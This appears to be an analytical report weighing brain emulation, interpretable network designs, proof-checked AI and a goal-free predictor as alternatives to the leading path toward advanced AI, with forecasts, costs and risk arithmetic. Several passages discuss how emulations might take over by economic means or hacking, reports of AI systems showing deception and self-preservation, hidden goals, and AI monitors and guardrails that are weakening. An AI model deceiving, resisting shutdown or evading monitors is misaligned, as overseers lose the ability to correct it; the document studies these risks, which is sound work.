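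Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, but they know much less about how it changes over hours or days. The microscopes that show connections between neurons in enough detail kill the tissue, so nobody can look at the same connection again the next day. Small chemical differences also matter. Sedatives such as Valium interfere with new memories, and antidepressants change how people respond emotionally. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore behave like someone permanently under the influence of an unfamiliar drug.

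One way to find the learning rules is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, and preserve and examine them at different times. Each measurement might cost $30–100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, but a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, more than the cheapest estimate for the scanning equipment. Nobody knows how many will be needed, whereas adding microscopes would speed up a scan fairly predictably. The neurons also take one to three months to mature, which limits how quickly researchers can use the results of one round to plan the next.

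There are two reasons for optimism. The rules are probably similar in most people, so researchers might have to discover them only once. Researchers have also made some progress with simpler circuits. Januszewski and Jain describe a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a connectome of part of the hindbrain with other information to model how the circuit learns. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The circuit is small and specialised for predicting sensory signals, so modelling it is a long way from modelling human memory.

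### When might the option expire?

Most forecasts give a date for AGI or for AI that can automate research. The option could expire soon after that date, but nobody can directly forecast when the leading path will produce something irreversible.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on nearly all their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times their cost. The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent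 chance of it happening before 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Other forecasters expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that AI better than the best human researchers at AI research would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. A news report from the same month, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), also describes experts who think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027.

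The definitions do not explain a gap of more than twenty years. Lifland and colleagues describe an AI that would outperform top experts, which is a higher standard of ability than the panel's, although the panel also required low cost and general agreement. The dates of the forecasts explain a little more. In the autumn, after the panel had answered, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. That estimate was the biggest reason Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast.

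Recent results favour the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over 18 months and found that superforecasters had predicted much slower progress than occurred, and experts somewhat slower. In a 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, which its AI agents had found. In the 2026 survey, experts expected that by the end of the year AI could reliably complete software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours. One model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

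These misses do not prove that AGI is a year away. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic output so far, and the panel's definition covers every kind of office work. The faster forecast also depends heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. In August the AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues' group, judged progress to be only 70–90 per cent as fast as in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. By November it thought AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of that scenario. After changing so much in three months, the forecast could change again, but a funder should still not plan on having until 2050.

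On the experts' median figures, there is about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), which leaves a 60 per cent chance that the option is still open. Suppose a funder gives human emulation a one-in-five chance of being ready by then. If the two are independent, emulation has a 12 per cent chance of arriving in time. If the forecast by Lifland and colleagues is right, the chance is close to zero, so a funder who gives the two forecasts equal weight should use about 6 per cent. The pessimistic version of the earlier two-stage example assumed a 10 per cent chance that a viable substitute would be both ready and adopted. The 6 per cent estimate is already lower, and it doesn't account for the possibility that developers would refuse to switch.

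### The case against paying early

Superintelligent AI could do much of the remaining neuroscience, so emulation might arrive soon after AGI, though probably not immediately. Researchers would have to work out the learning rules and test them on mice before scanning a person, because the scan destroys the brain and they cannot go back for information they missed. They would also have to watch the emulation long enough to see whether it stays sane. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, however good the planning. Six months would be very quick, even with about $10 billion of equipment, and a year or more is more likely. Until then, the world would be relying on the kind of AI that emulation was supposed to replace.

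Money spent now might barely shorten this delay. Superintelligent AI would repeat or improve on most of the earlier research, just as modern software has surpassed the hand tracing of the 1970s. Suppose AGI is ten years away, the field spends $600 million before then, and that work brings emulation forward by only two months. A funder who provided $100 million could take credit for about a sixth of the benefit, or roughly ten days.

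Finishing ten days sooner would matter only if emulation would otherwise arrive too late. Suppose governments pause AI development once AGI exists, the pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, and emulation takes *T* months. The pause lasts long enough with probability e^(−*hT*). Finishing Δ months sooner raises this probability by about *h*Δe^(−*hT*), which is largest when the pause lasts *T* months on average. With *T* = 12 and Δ = 0.3 (about ten days), the gain is 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or 0.9 percentage points. This is the best case, and it applies only if governments agree to a pause. The two months are a guess, but even if the true figure were six, the gain would be only about 3 points.

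### Could money, AI or a pause change the answer?

The calculation includes only time saved, not what the funder learns. A successful fly or fish emulation would show that the method can work and which biological details it needs. Governments deciding whether to pause AI might want to know whether a substitute is one year away or fifty. But the small-animal project would take three to eight years, so under the fastest AI forecasts its results would come after the decision.

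Supporters can also reply that $100 million is too small a budget to judge by. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the leading path to advanced AI, and a brain emulation programme on that scale would certainly bring the dates forward. It could order thousands of microscopes and run millions of cell experiments at once. It could also overlap the stages, as governments did when they paid for vaccine factories before the trials had finished. Money would do less to speed up training in a field of 500 people, or to make neurons mature faster. A rushed programme might also scan a human brain before anyone knew which proteins to label, and then have to start again with another.

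AI that falls short of superintelligence is already helping with emulation research, most clearly with proofreading. If it helped as much with experiments, a human emulation might arrive well before the late 2040s. Schons doubts that AI can speed up the whole process that much, because many of the steps involve handling tissue and each step depends on the one before. The same AI would also speed up AI research, which is mostly software and calculation. Better AI could therefore make emulation arrive earlier but speed up the arrival of advanced AI even more.

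A long pause is the strongest reply, especially if it began before superintelligent AI existed. No such AI could then repeat the early research, so the research would keep its value. Suppose emulation needs another 20 years, and a pause starting at today's level of AI has the same chance of collapsing each year and lasts 20 years on average. Emulation would have a 37 per cent chance of being ready before the pause ended. If early research saved two years, the chance would rise to 41 per cent, a gain of about 4 points instead of less than 1. A pause that began after superintelligent AI arrived might need to last only a year or two, but people would have to trust that AI to design the emulation and check that it worked.

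## Would brain emulation be safer, and could research on it do harm?

A long pause could give researchers time to develop brain emulation, but waiting for it makes sense only if emulations would be safer than the AI they replaced. Supporters think they would be, because an emulation would start with human motives. Critics doubt that those motives would survive what people might do with an emulation. They also fear that the research would help somebody build a more dangerous kind of AI before anyone finished an emulation.

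### Why copying a person might be safer

Developers on the leading path have to train their systems to care about what people care about, and nobody knows how to do this reliably. An emulation of a considerate person should be considerate from the start, because it would reproduce the mechanisms that made that person considerate. Eth (2017) adds in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that small mistakes in an emulation might be tolerable, since brains cope with small disturbances. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in a human mind.

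An emulation's abilities would also be familiar. A new AI system might have skills far beyond those of its developers, but a copy of an accountant would at first have an accountant's skills. Eth points out that billions of minds at that level already exist and none has taken over the world. Salamon argues that this familiarity would let people prepare many safeguards before the first emulation existed.

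Emulations could then help make other AI safe. Developers could have them check an AI system's decisions, or give the system far more human feedback during training than living people have time to give. Emulations would run faster on faster computers, so they could keep track of the AI programs they were studying more easily than living people could. If emulations did useful work, companies would also gain less from building other kinds of AI.

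Most of this help depends on emulations being cheap and fast. The first ones would be slow and expensive, so they would be worth using only for work that needs a trusted human mind and that a living person could not do as well.

### What might go wrong

Bostrom doubted the main claims. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he replied that people understand how ordinary humans behave but would know much less about modified emulations. An emulation might need to be more accurate to keep a person's values than to do profitable work, so companies could start using emulations before they were safe. Humans are also often unkind, and even an accurate copy could behave badly after gaining powers no human has had.

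Early emulations are likely to have errors. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom expected crude emulations with distorted minds to come before accurate ones. Eth's point about small disturbances is only partly reassuring. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, but learning is easier to disturb, as the effects of drugs show. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules could pass a psychiatrist's interview and then become less like the original person over the following months.

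Copying makes emulations both easier to control and more dangerous. A supervisor could restart the same emulation many times and test how it behaved before trusting it. However, a dictatorship could keep restoring its officials from a copy made when they were loyal. Copies of one person would also cooperate more easily than strangers. Salamon warns that such a "clan" could take over by economic means or by hacking. This danger applies mainly to later, cheaper emulations, since early ones would be too expensive to copy in large numbers. The high cost of early emulations creates another danger, because only a few governments and companies could afford any. If emulations are conscious, their owners could also make large numbers of them suffer.

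Self-modification could undo emulation's main safety advantage. Nobody knows how to make a brain more intelligent without changing its values, but an emulation could try random changes on copies of itself and keep the copies that performed best. Most changes would do damage, so the people willing to use this method would tend to be those who did not mind creating many damaged minds. The first volunteers would already be unusually tolerant of risk, because the scan would destroy their brains. Long gaps between changes would give each improved copy time to look for a safer method, but only if everyone with the technology agreed to wait.

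Competition could have similar effects. Eth discusses *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson imagines a world where emulations cost less than human workers. Employers would copy whoever was most profitable. Hanson expects these workers to be smarter, more patient and probably more law-abiding than most people today. But Eth notes that the same competition could lead companies to skip safeguards when building more advanced AI.

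### The second transition

Even if emulations behaved well, other kinds of AI would probably become more powerful in the end, because the human brain's structure limits how far people could improve an emulation. Bostrom therefore warns of a second transition, from emulations to AI that people design without copying a brain. Emulation might only postpone that transition, so a fair comparison has to add together the risks of both transitions.

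Suppose that going straight to designed AI carries a 30 per cent risk of disaster, and that the arrival of emulations carries a 5 per cent risk. If emulations come first, the world faces the risk from designed AI only if it gets through the arrival of emulations safely. Emulations that are very good at making designed AI safe might cut its risk to 15 per cent, making the total risk 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15, or about 19 per cent. If they cut it only to 28 per cent, the total is about 32 per cent, which is higher than the risk of going straight to designed AI.

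| Route | Risk when emulations arrive | Risk when designed AI arrives | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to designed AI | None | 30 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Emulation first, large benefit | 5 per cent | 15 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Emulation first, small benefit | 5 per cent | 28 per cent | 32 per cent |

With these numbers, emulation is worth having first only if it brings the risk from designed AI below about 26 per cent. If the arrival of emulations carried a 10 per cent risk instead, the threshold would be 22 per cent.

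Bostrom gave several reasons why the second transition might be safer than a direct one. The change would be less sudden, because the world would already contain many fast digital minds. The gap in ability between the new AI and those trying to control it would be smaller. The group that led in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI without close rivals. However, a slow transition gives more groups time to catch up, and Bostrom thought a world with several competing powers could be worse.

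Eth is more optimistic and argues that if a team of highly capable emulations could not build safe AI, ordinary humans would be even less likely to succeed. This argument is persuasive if both teams work under the same conditions, but a careful human team with no serious rivals might do better than a more capable emulated team racing against others. Emulations could also avoid the second risk if they helped governments enforce a permanent ban on designed AI.

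### Brain-inspired AI and the tools that lead to it

A programme to build emulations might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. Eth reports that Bostrom considered this more dangerous than either emulation or designed AI. Neuromorphic AI would be messier than designed AI, and so harder to give chosen values, and it would also lack the human values of an emulation. Bostrom was less sure how to rank the other two, although Eth reads him as leaning towards designed AI. Eth thinks emulation is the safest of the three, and therefore that AI becomes less safe as it becomes more like a brain, until it is very close to an exact copy.

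The part of this ranking about designed AI is out of date because Bostrom assumed that engineers could design AI carefully enough to understand it. The leading approach now is to train neural networks whose reasoning is also hard to understand, so brain-inspired AI may not be much more dangerous than what developers already build.

If brain-inspired AI is more dangerous than the leading path, a funder needs to know whether a programme is more likely to bring emulation or brain-inspired AI first. Suppose the risk is 30 per cent on the leading path, 50 per cent with brain-inspired AI and 19 per cent with emulation, the total from the favourable case above. Getting emulation first would lower the risk by 11 percentage points, while getting brain-inspired AI first would raise it by 20. The programme would therefore reduce risk only if it were nearly twice as likely to bring emulation first as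 brain-inspired AI. In the unfavourable case, emulation's total risk is 32 per cent, so the programme would increase risk whichever came first.

Eth tries to improve those odds by choosing which tools to fund. Faster computers help emulation, brain-inspired AI and designed AI. They may help emulation more than brain-inspired AI, because an emulation has to reproduce more detail. But they also make it easier to build a powerful AI that nobody understands. Ordinary AI research mainly helps designed AI. Neuroscience helps both brain-based routes, but emulation needs more of the fine detail, while brain-inspired AI needs general principles.

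Eth favors nanoscale neural probes, which would record activity inside a living brain in finer detail than a single cell. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them, because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells, and methods that destroy the brain cannot record that processing as it happens. Brain-inspired AI could be built without the probes, since its designers could fill any gaps with their own methods.

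The probes would also help brain-inspired AI, but Eth thinks they could still change which technology comes first. Suppose brain-inspired AI would arrive in 2055 and emulation in 2057 without the probes, but in 2052 and 2051 with them. Emulation would then come first. But if designed AI, the leading path, becomes very powerful before then, say in 2035, the probes won't change which technology comes first.

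The probes do not exist yet, and the plan Zanichelli and colleagues describe does not require waiting for them. Probes good enough for emulation would also let researchers see how connections in a living brain change as it learns, which may be what builders of brain-inspired AI most need to know.

### The danger of partial success

Researchers would have to work up to a complete emulation by modelling single neurons, then small circuits, then whole regions, and they would understand some kinds of cell long before others. Each partial emulation could help AI developers, who can use any mechanism that improves performance without emulating a whole person. A programme that solved half the problem might therefore do more harm than one that solved none, because it would speed up AI without providing a trustworthy human mind. On this argument, the research is harmful until it fully succeeds, and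 it is more likely to stall partway.

At least one company already hopes to profit from partial knowledge of the brain. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a start-up that wants to build AI models that use much less power than language models. It plans to study cortical columns, groups of neurons thought to be important for processing information, in its own neuroscience laboratory equipped with electron microscopes. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. If an emulation project developed cheaper ways to study the same structures, Flourish would have good reason to use them.

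AI developers can also train a model directly on brain data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train one on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such scans are too coarse for the project to emulate anyone. But a neural network trained on much more detailed recordings might learn to imitate some of the brain's abilities without anyone understanding how the brain produces them.

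Emulation researchers may be tempted to use similar shortcuts. If they could not measure how connections between neurons strengthen, they could train an artificial learning rule until the model was good at remembering. That would make the model more capable, but not necessarily more like the original person. It might behave like that person for half a minute, then become less human as it learned. Leaving out learning would reveal less to AI developers, but the emulation would be of little use.

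A single secret project could in principle keep its partial results from AI developers until it finished. But it would have to hire many of the field's specialists, keep working for decades and stop people who left from using what they had learned. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively recommend open research and freely available software instead. They think openness would make emulation safer if people can keep the computers running emulations secure, but possibly more dangerous if they cannot. Openness would also make it easier for AI developers to use partial results, even if those computers were secure.

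### Mapping connections without studying learning

Some brain research may be much safer than the rest. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes's theory that the brain has two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, learns from experience, somewhat as an artificial neural network does. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, provides innate drives such as hunger, fear of pain and the beginnings of compassion.

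In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes argues that the cortex uses a learning algorithm more powerful than language models, and that someone will eventually work it out or reinvent it. He expects this to lead to superintelligence. If he is right, understanding the steering subsystem first would be safer, because developers would then know more about how to give the new AI humane motives. But most neuroscientists interested in algorithms study the learning subsystem.

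A wiring map helps explain the brain's steering systems more than its learning. Connections in the cortex mostly record what one brain has learned, so mapping them reveals little about how it learns, just as a trained neural network's weights reveal little about how its developers trained it. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, so a map of their connections should reveal much more about what they do.

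Byrnes also thinks brain maps could help emulation catch up. If complete maps of the human brain existed before anyone understood the cortex, emulation might follow soon after that understanding, and with good secrecy and luck it might even come first. But if researchers understood the cortex and not the drives, they might create highly intelligent emulations without the motives that were supposed to make them safe.

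In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose to improve the leading path to advanced AI by mapping the deep-brain circuits involved in reward, self-control and social behaviour. The maps would guide the design of the rewards used in AI training. They argue that current methods, such as asking people to rate a model's answers, shape its outward behaviour but seem to leave its internal goals untouched. The maps might help, but a drive that makes a child affectionate works together with a human body and years of upbringing, and could have quite different effects in a neural network.

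Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that two supporters of emulation, Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg, concluded that it might not help AI research much, because it need not depend on a better understanding of the brain's algorithms. This is hard to accept for an emulation that can learn, since researchers would have to discover and test the rules by which its connections change. Koene's argument for emulation as a hedge against a stall in AI progress also depends on brain research giving AI researchers new ideas.

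### Would $100 million speed up AI?

Neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far. Of 20 well-known advances in neural networks, perhaps two drew directly on brain research: the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional network, a design often used for images. Both date from before 1990. Most of the others, including the transformer design behind today's language models, came from mathematics and engineering. The world spends perhaps $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development, but only a few billion on basic research into how brains compute.

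A rough calculation based on this record suggests that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. Suppose neuroscience accounts for 3 per cent of AI progress, and $100 million pays for 7 per cent of a year's relevant neuroscience. The acceleration is then 0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days. Other plausible inputs give results from about four hours to four days.

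The calculation can also allow for a major discovery. If neuroscience had a 20 per cent chance each decade of finding something that brought advanced AI forward by five years, the average speed-up would be one year per decade. That would raise neuroscience's contribution from 3 to 10 per cent, and the same $100 million would then bring AI forward by about 2.6 days.

These figures are based on the assumption that emulation research is like typical neuroscience. Someone who fears partial emulations would reply that emulation programmes deliberately look for the mechanisms that make brains intelligent. If spending $100 million on these programmes had a 1 per cent chance of finding something that brought advanced AI forward by five years, the average acceleration would be about 18 days. Past contributions are a poor guide to that chance, because nobody has yet understood the brain's way of learning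 well enough to copy it.

Losing even one day of preparation for AI may matter, because the benefit of the same money is small too. The earlier estimate was that $100 million would make emulation available about ten days sooner, which would help only if governments paused AI development. If the chance of a suitable pause is below about 8 per cent, the average gain is less than the 0.8 days lost. This crudely assumes that a day's delay to emulation is as bad as a day's less preparation for AI.

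### Which neuroscience each side would fund

The most important disagreement is over whether the brain has a much better way of learning than current AI does. If it does not, partial emulations are fairly harmless. If it does, the risk depends on whether researchers can map the brain without discovering how it learns. Byrnes thinks they largely can, while critics of emulation research expect any project that makes real progress to reveal a lot about learning. They also disagree about how likely a project is to reach a complete emulation once it has started.

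Spillover from brain research will make little difference if the leading path to advanced AI soon produces superintelligence without help from neuroscience. But if that path stalls, a discovery about the cortex could restart progress. Spillover is therefore most dangerous when the leading path stalls, which is also when Koene thinks emulation research would be most useful.

| View | Would fund | Would avoid |
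|---|---|---|
| Partial emulations are dangerous | Wiring maps at most, or a full emulation effort if somebody else has already discovered how the brain learns | Detailed models of neurons and experiments on learning |
| Byrnes | Wiring maps, especially of the hypothalamus and brainstem | Work on how the cortex learns |
| Eth | Nanoscale probes | Letting other neuroscience get far ahead of the probes |
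| Spillover is tiny | Whatever gives the best value, including experiments on learning | Nothing on safety grounds |

Mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem is the easiest of these to defend because it reveals relatively little about learning and could be useful even if nobody builds an emulation. Experiments on how neurons learn are the most disputed, but emulation cannot succeed without them. A cautious funder could therefore pay for maps now and postpone most of the learning experiments until governments had paused AI development. This plan would make sense only if the pause was likely to last until an emulation was ready, because the results would still be available to AI developers when the pause ended.

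## What could interpretable architectures offer, and at what cost?

Interpretable architectures could be ready much sooner than brain emulation, because researchers can build them with today's chips and data. Some teams have already trained small language models whose internal workings people can partly read. Others are working on AI systems that come with a proof that their plans are safe, or on systems that make predictions but have no goals. These last two approaches are interpretable only in a loose sense, since a proof or a lack of goals could make a system easier to trust even if nobody can read its internal workings.

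### Training networks that people can read

A neural network's weights are adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections between its neurons. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to many others and may help with several unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this by training networks in which nearly all the weights are zero, which effectively removes those connections. After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. It starts with every connection in place and removes more as training continues, until only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero in the sparsest models.

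The models were trained on computer code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers froze the circuit instead and left the rest of the network running, performance dropped sharply, which confirmed that the model needed the circuit.

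The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and a later part of the network copies that record to the end of the text. Working out a circuit like this took a researcher about a day. Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list, using an average over everything the model has read so far. The researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes on very long lists, because these dilute the average, and it did. This is strong evidence that they understood the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

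Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. If a leading model cost $1 billion to train, a sparse equivalent would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner thought $1 trillion was about the most anyone could spend on a single computing cluster. Gao and colleagues do not expect to build a leading model this way. They would like to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and use them to learn what to look for in larger ones.

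Researchers found less demanding designs in 2026, although most of them make less of the network readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. The team built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used software to label over a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text with them. They then added a layer of concepts just before the model's output. The model's score for each possible word is the sum of contributions from named concepts and an unnamed remainder. If "aspirin" scores 5, for example, 3 might come from a concept for medicines, 1 from a concept for pain and 1 from the remainder. A user can turn a concept down to change what the model writes without retraining it.

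To measure the concept layer's effect on performance, the team trained models with and without it, using about 1,000 times as much compute for the largest as for the smallest. The layer made the models slightly worse, but the penalty did not grow with size. Larger models also predicted the concept labels more accurately and relied less on the unnamed remainder. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This suggests that the layer carries a fairly small penalty, but the tests with and without the layer are better evidence because the open models also differed from Steerling-8B in data and design.

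The parts of an ordinary language model all write to one shared internal record, which makes it hard to tell which part did what. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) describes a design with two records, one for the parts that move information between words and one for the parts that process each word. The design also limits how much the parts that move information can mix their results. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a model that passes its activity through readable features. The model saves memory by defining those features with a fixed mathematical rule instead of a large learned dictionary.

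| Design | Size tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse models | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Dual-Stream Transformer | 29 million parameters | Prediction error 2.5 to 8 per cent higher |
| Parity bottleneck layers | About the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model | A "modest interpretability tax" |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Small penalty that does not grow with size |

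Removing even a small increase in prediction error can take a lot of compute. Early measurements of language models suggested that ten times as much compute reduces the error by about 11 per cent. At that rate, a developer would need about 1.6 times the compute to cancel a 2.5 per cent increase in error, and 4.7 times to cancel an 8 per cent increase.

### Systems that prove their plans are safe

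In 2024, researchers including David Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio proposed "guaranteed safe AI". Their approach needs a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions) and a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable. The AI has to supply a proof that its plan meets the specification, and a separate program checks the proof.

Suppose an AI system manages a power grid. For each plan, it might have to prove that the chance of a blackout is below one in a million according to the world model. Finding such a proof could be very difficult, but checking it is mechanical. The network that produced the plan can be completely unreadable, because people only have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification. The last two are the weak points. If the world model leaves out the possibility that a human operator ignores a warning, the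 proof doesn't cover blackouts caused that way.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up. One strand was to build the mathematical tools, and another to develop specialised AI systems that could use them. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a grant listing, gives a budget of £18 million for the main phase of the AI strand. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025), applications were due by 1 October 2025, and work would run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

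ARIA cancelled the strand about eight weeks after the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, so it made more sense to expand the tools for the next generation of AI to use than to pay for specialised systems. Nora Ammann has since taken over as programme director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a shift towards practical applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Those are sensible places to start, because engineers can describe a chip or a program far more exactly than an economy or a battlefield.

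ARIA dropped this strand before its main phase began, although Adner and Levinthal had doubted that organisations could abandon open-ended research. The decision also meant that ARIA was paying for tools that will mostly be used with models from the leading path, rather than for a specialised system that might have become a partial substitute for that path.

### A predictor with no goals

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. In LawZero's launch statement, he warned that leading AI systems already showed signs of deception and self-preservation, and that these would increase as the systems became more capable and independent. A language model learns to imitate text written by people with goals, and further training rewards it for achieving results. Either could give it goals that nobody chose. Scientist AI would instead explain the data it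 sees and estimate how likely statements are to be true. LawZero argues that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another, just as a scientific theory describes what happens without recommending it.

The first planned use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail on other AI systems. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) explains that Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an AI agent's next action will do harm, and block it if the chance is too high. The guardrail would have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail that catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the others would block 95 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Users who saw mostly false alarms might turn it off.

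LawZero started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, and has since received a grant from the Gates Foundation. In July 2026 it published a mathematical safety case, which *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) describes as a new framework for building an honest predictor. Later that month, Nvidia donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) called essential for training and evaluating the main components at scale, so the most important tests were still to come. A mathematical argument applies to a trained system only if that system meets the argument's assumptions.

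Researchers also don't yet have a good measurement of how much ability Scientist AI would give up. Dung and Mai expected the loss to be large, and many customers want AI that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. These customers could turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action. This would bring back much of the lost usefulness but also much of the danger.

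### Why these options cost less than brain emulation

Developers of interpretable AI can use existing chips, data and engineers. By a common rule of thumb, Steerling-8B's final training run would take about 45,000 hours on one H100 chip, which would cost roughly $90,000 at $2 an hour. Staff, labelling and failed attempts would have cost much more, but the total is probably still far below the $100 million that Schons estimates for a fly or fish emulation. LawZero's first budget works out at $20 million a year.

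Readable models can also be tested sooner. A team can train a small one in weeks and learn whether the design works, while an emulation project might need years to reach its first convincing test. Full development would be quicker too, although the delay relative to the leading path depends on how much extra compute the design needs. At the pace Aschenbrenner forecast, effective compute grows tenfold about every ten months, so a readable design that needs twice the compute would be about three months behind. One that needs 100 to 1,000 times as much would be 19 to 29 months behind. These figures are optimistic because they assume the design still works at that size and that somebody spends as much on the readable model as companies spend on the leading one.

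Work on readable networks can also make the leading path safer even if it is only partly finished, whereas a partial brain emulation may mainly help people who want to build brain-inspired AI. For example, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and added "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal activity. They changed the sparse model's record of which kind of quotation mark had opened the text, then used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close with the other kind of mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. If the method worked on larger models, researchers could use a readable model to investigate an unreadable one.

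### A second path or safety research on the first?

Steerling-8B and the sparse models are poor insurance against a stall in the leading path because they are also neural networks trained on large amounts of data. If that path stalls because the data runs out or chips stop improving, they will probably stall too. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, ask whether new ideas will be ready when today's dominant architecture reaches its limits. They want to take those ideas from neuroscience. That approach would be better insurance against a stall, but it has the spillover risks of brain research.

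If the leading path proves dangerous because models have hidden goals, readable networks could offer better protection, since a developer might find those goals and remove them. But criminals could misuse a readable model just as easily as an unreadable one. Readability also would not help much with the shared obstacle described earlier, that people may be unable to judge systems far more capable than themselves.

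| Programme | If the leading path proves dangerous | If the leading path stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Readable networks | A weaker substitute, or a way to find the danger | Little help, since they would probably stall too |
| Systems with proofs | Safer AI for jobs that engineers can describe exactly | More reliable use of existing AI |
| Scientist AI | A guardrail, or a substitute for research and advice | Little help if it needs the same data and computing |

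A funder can test whether a project is a substitute for the leading models by asking whether people could still use it after governments withdrew those models. Steerling-8B would pass, although it is much less capable than they are. ARIA's tools would be of limited use without an AI system to write the plans and proofs. Scientist AI would pass as a scientific adviser but not as a guardrail, because the models it was meant to check would be gone.

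A project that fails this test can still have value. Suppose a study has a 0.2 chance of finding a method that reduces the leading path's risk from 30 to 27 per cent, and developers would adopt the method 80 per cent of the time. If avoiding the unsafe outcome is again worth 500, the study's expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.03 × 500 = 2.4. In the pessimistic version of the two-stage example, where a substitute was ready and adopted only one time in ten, the expected benefit was 2.88 before subtracting the cost of the study. A modest improvement that developers would probably adopt can therefore be worth nearly as much as a complete substitute that they probably wouldn't. A study that cost 1 and might produce either would be worth slightly less than 2.4 + 2.88 − 1 = 4.28, because the two benefits overlap.

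However, money spent this way buys less insurance, because the improvement helps only while people keep using the leading path. If they had to abandon that path, a funder who had paid only for improvements would have no alternative to offer.

### Why readable systems may be needed more

The most common way to oversee an advanced AI model today is to have another AI monitor its actions and, where possible, its written reasoning. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that this was becoming less reliable. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to identify which foundations of oversight were likely to weaken. They recommended investing in newer methods as fallbacks, which is an argument for buying options, though not necessarily for a separate path to advanced AI.

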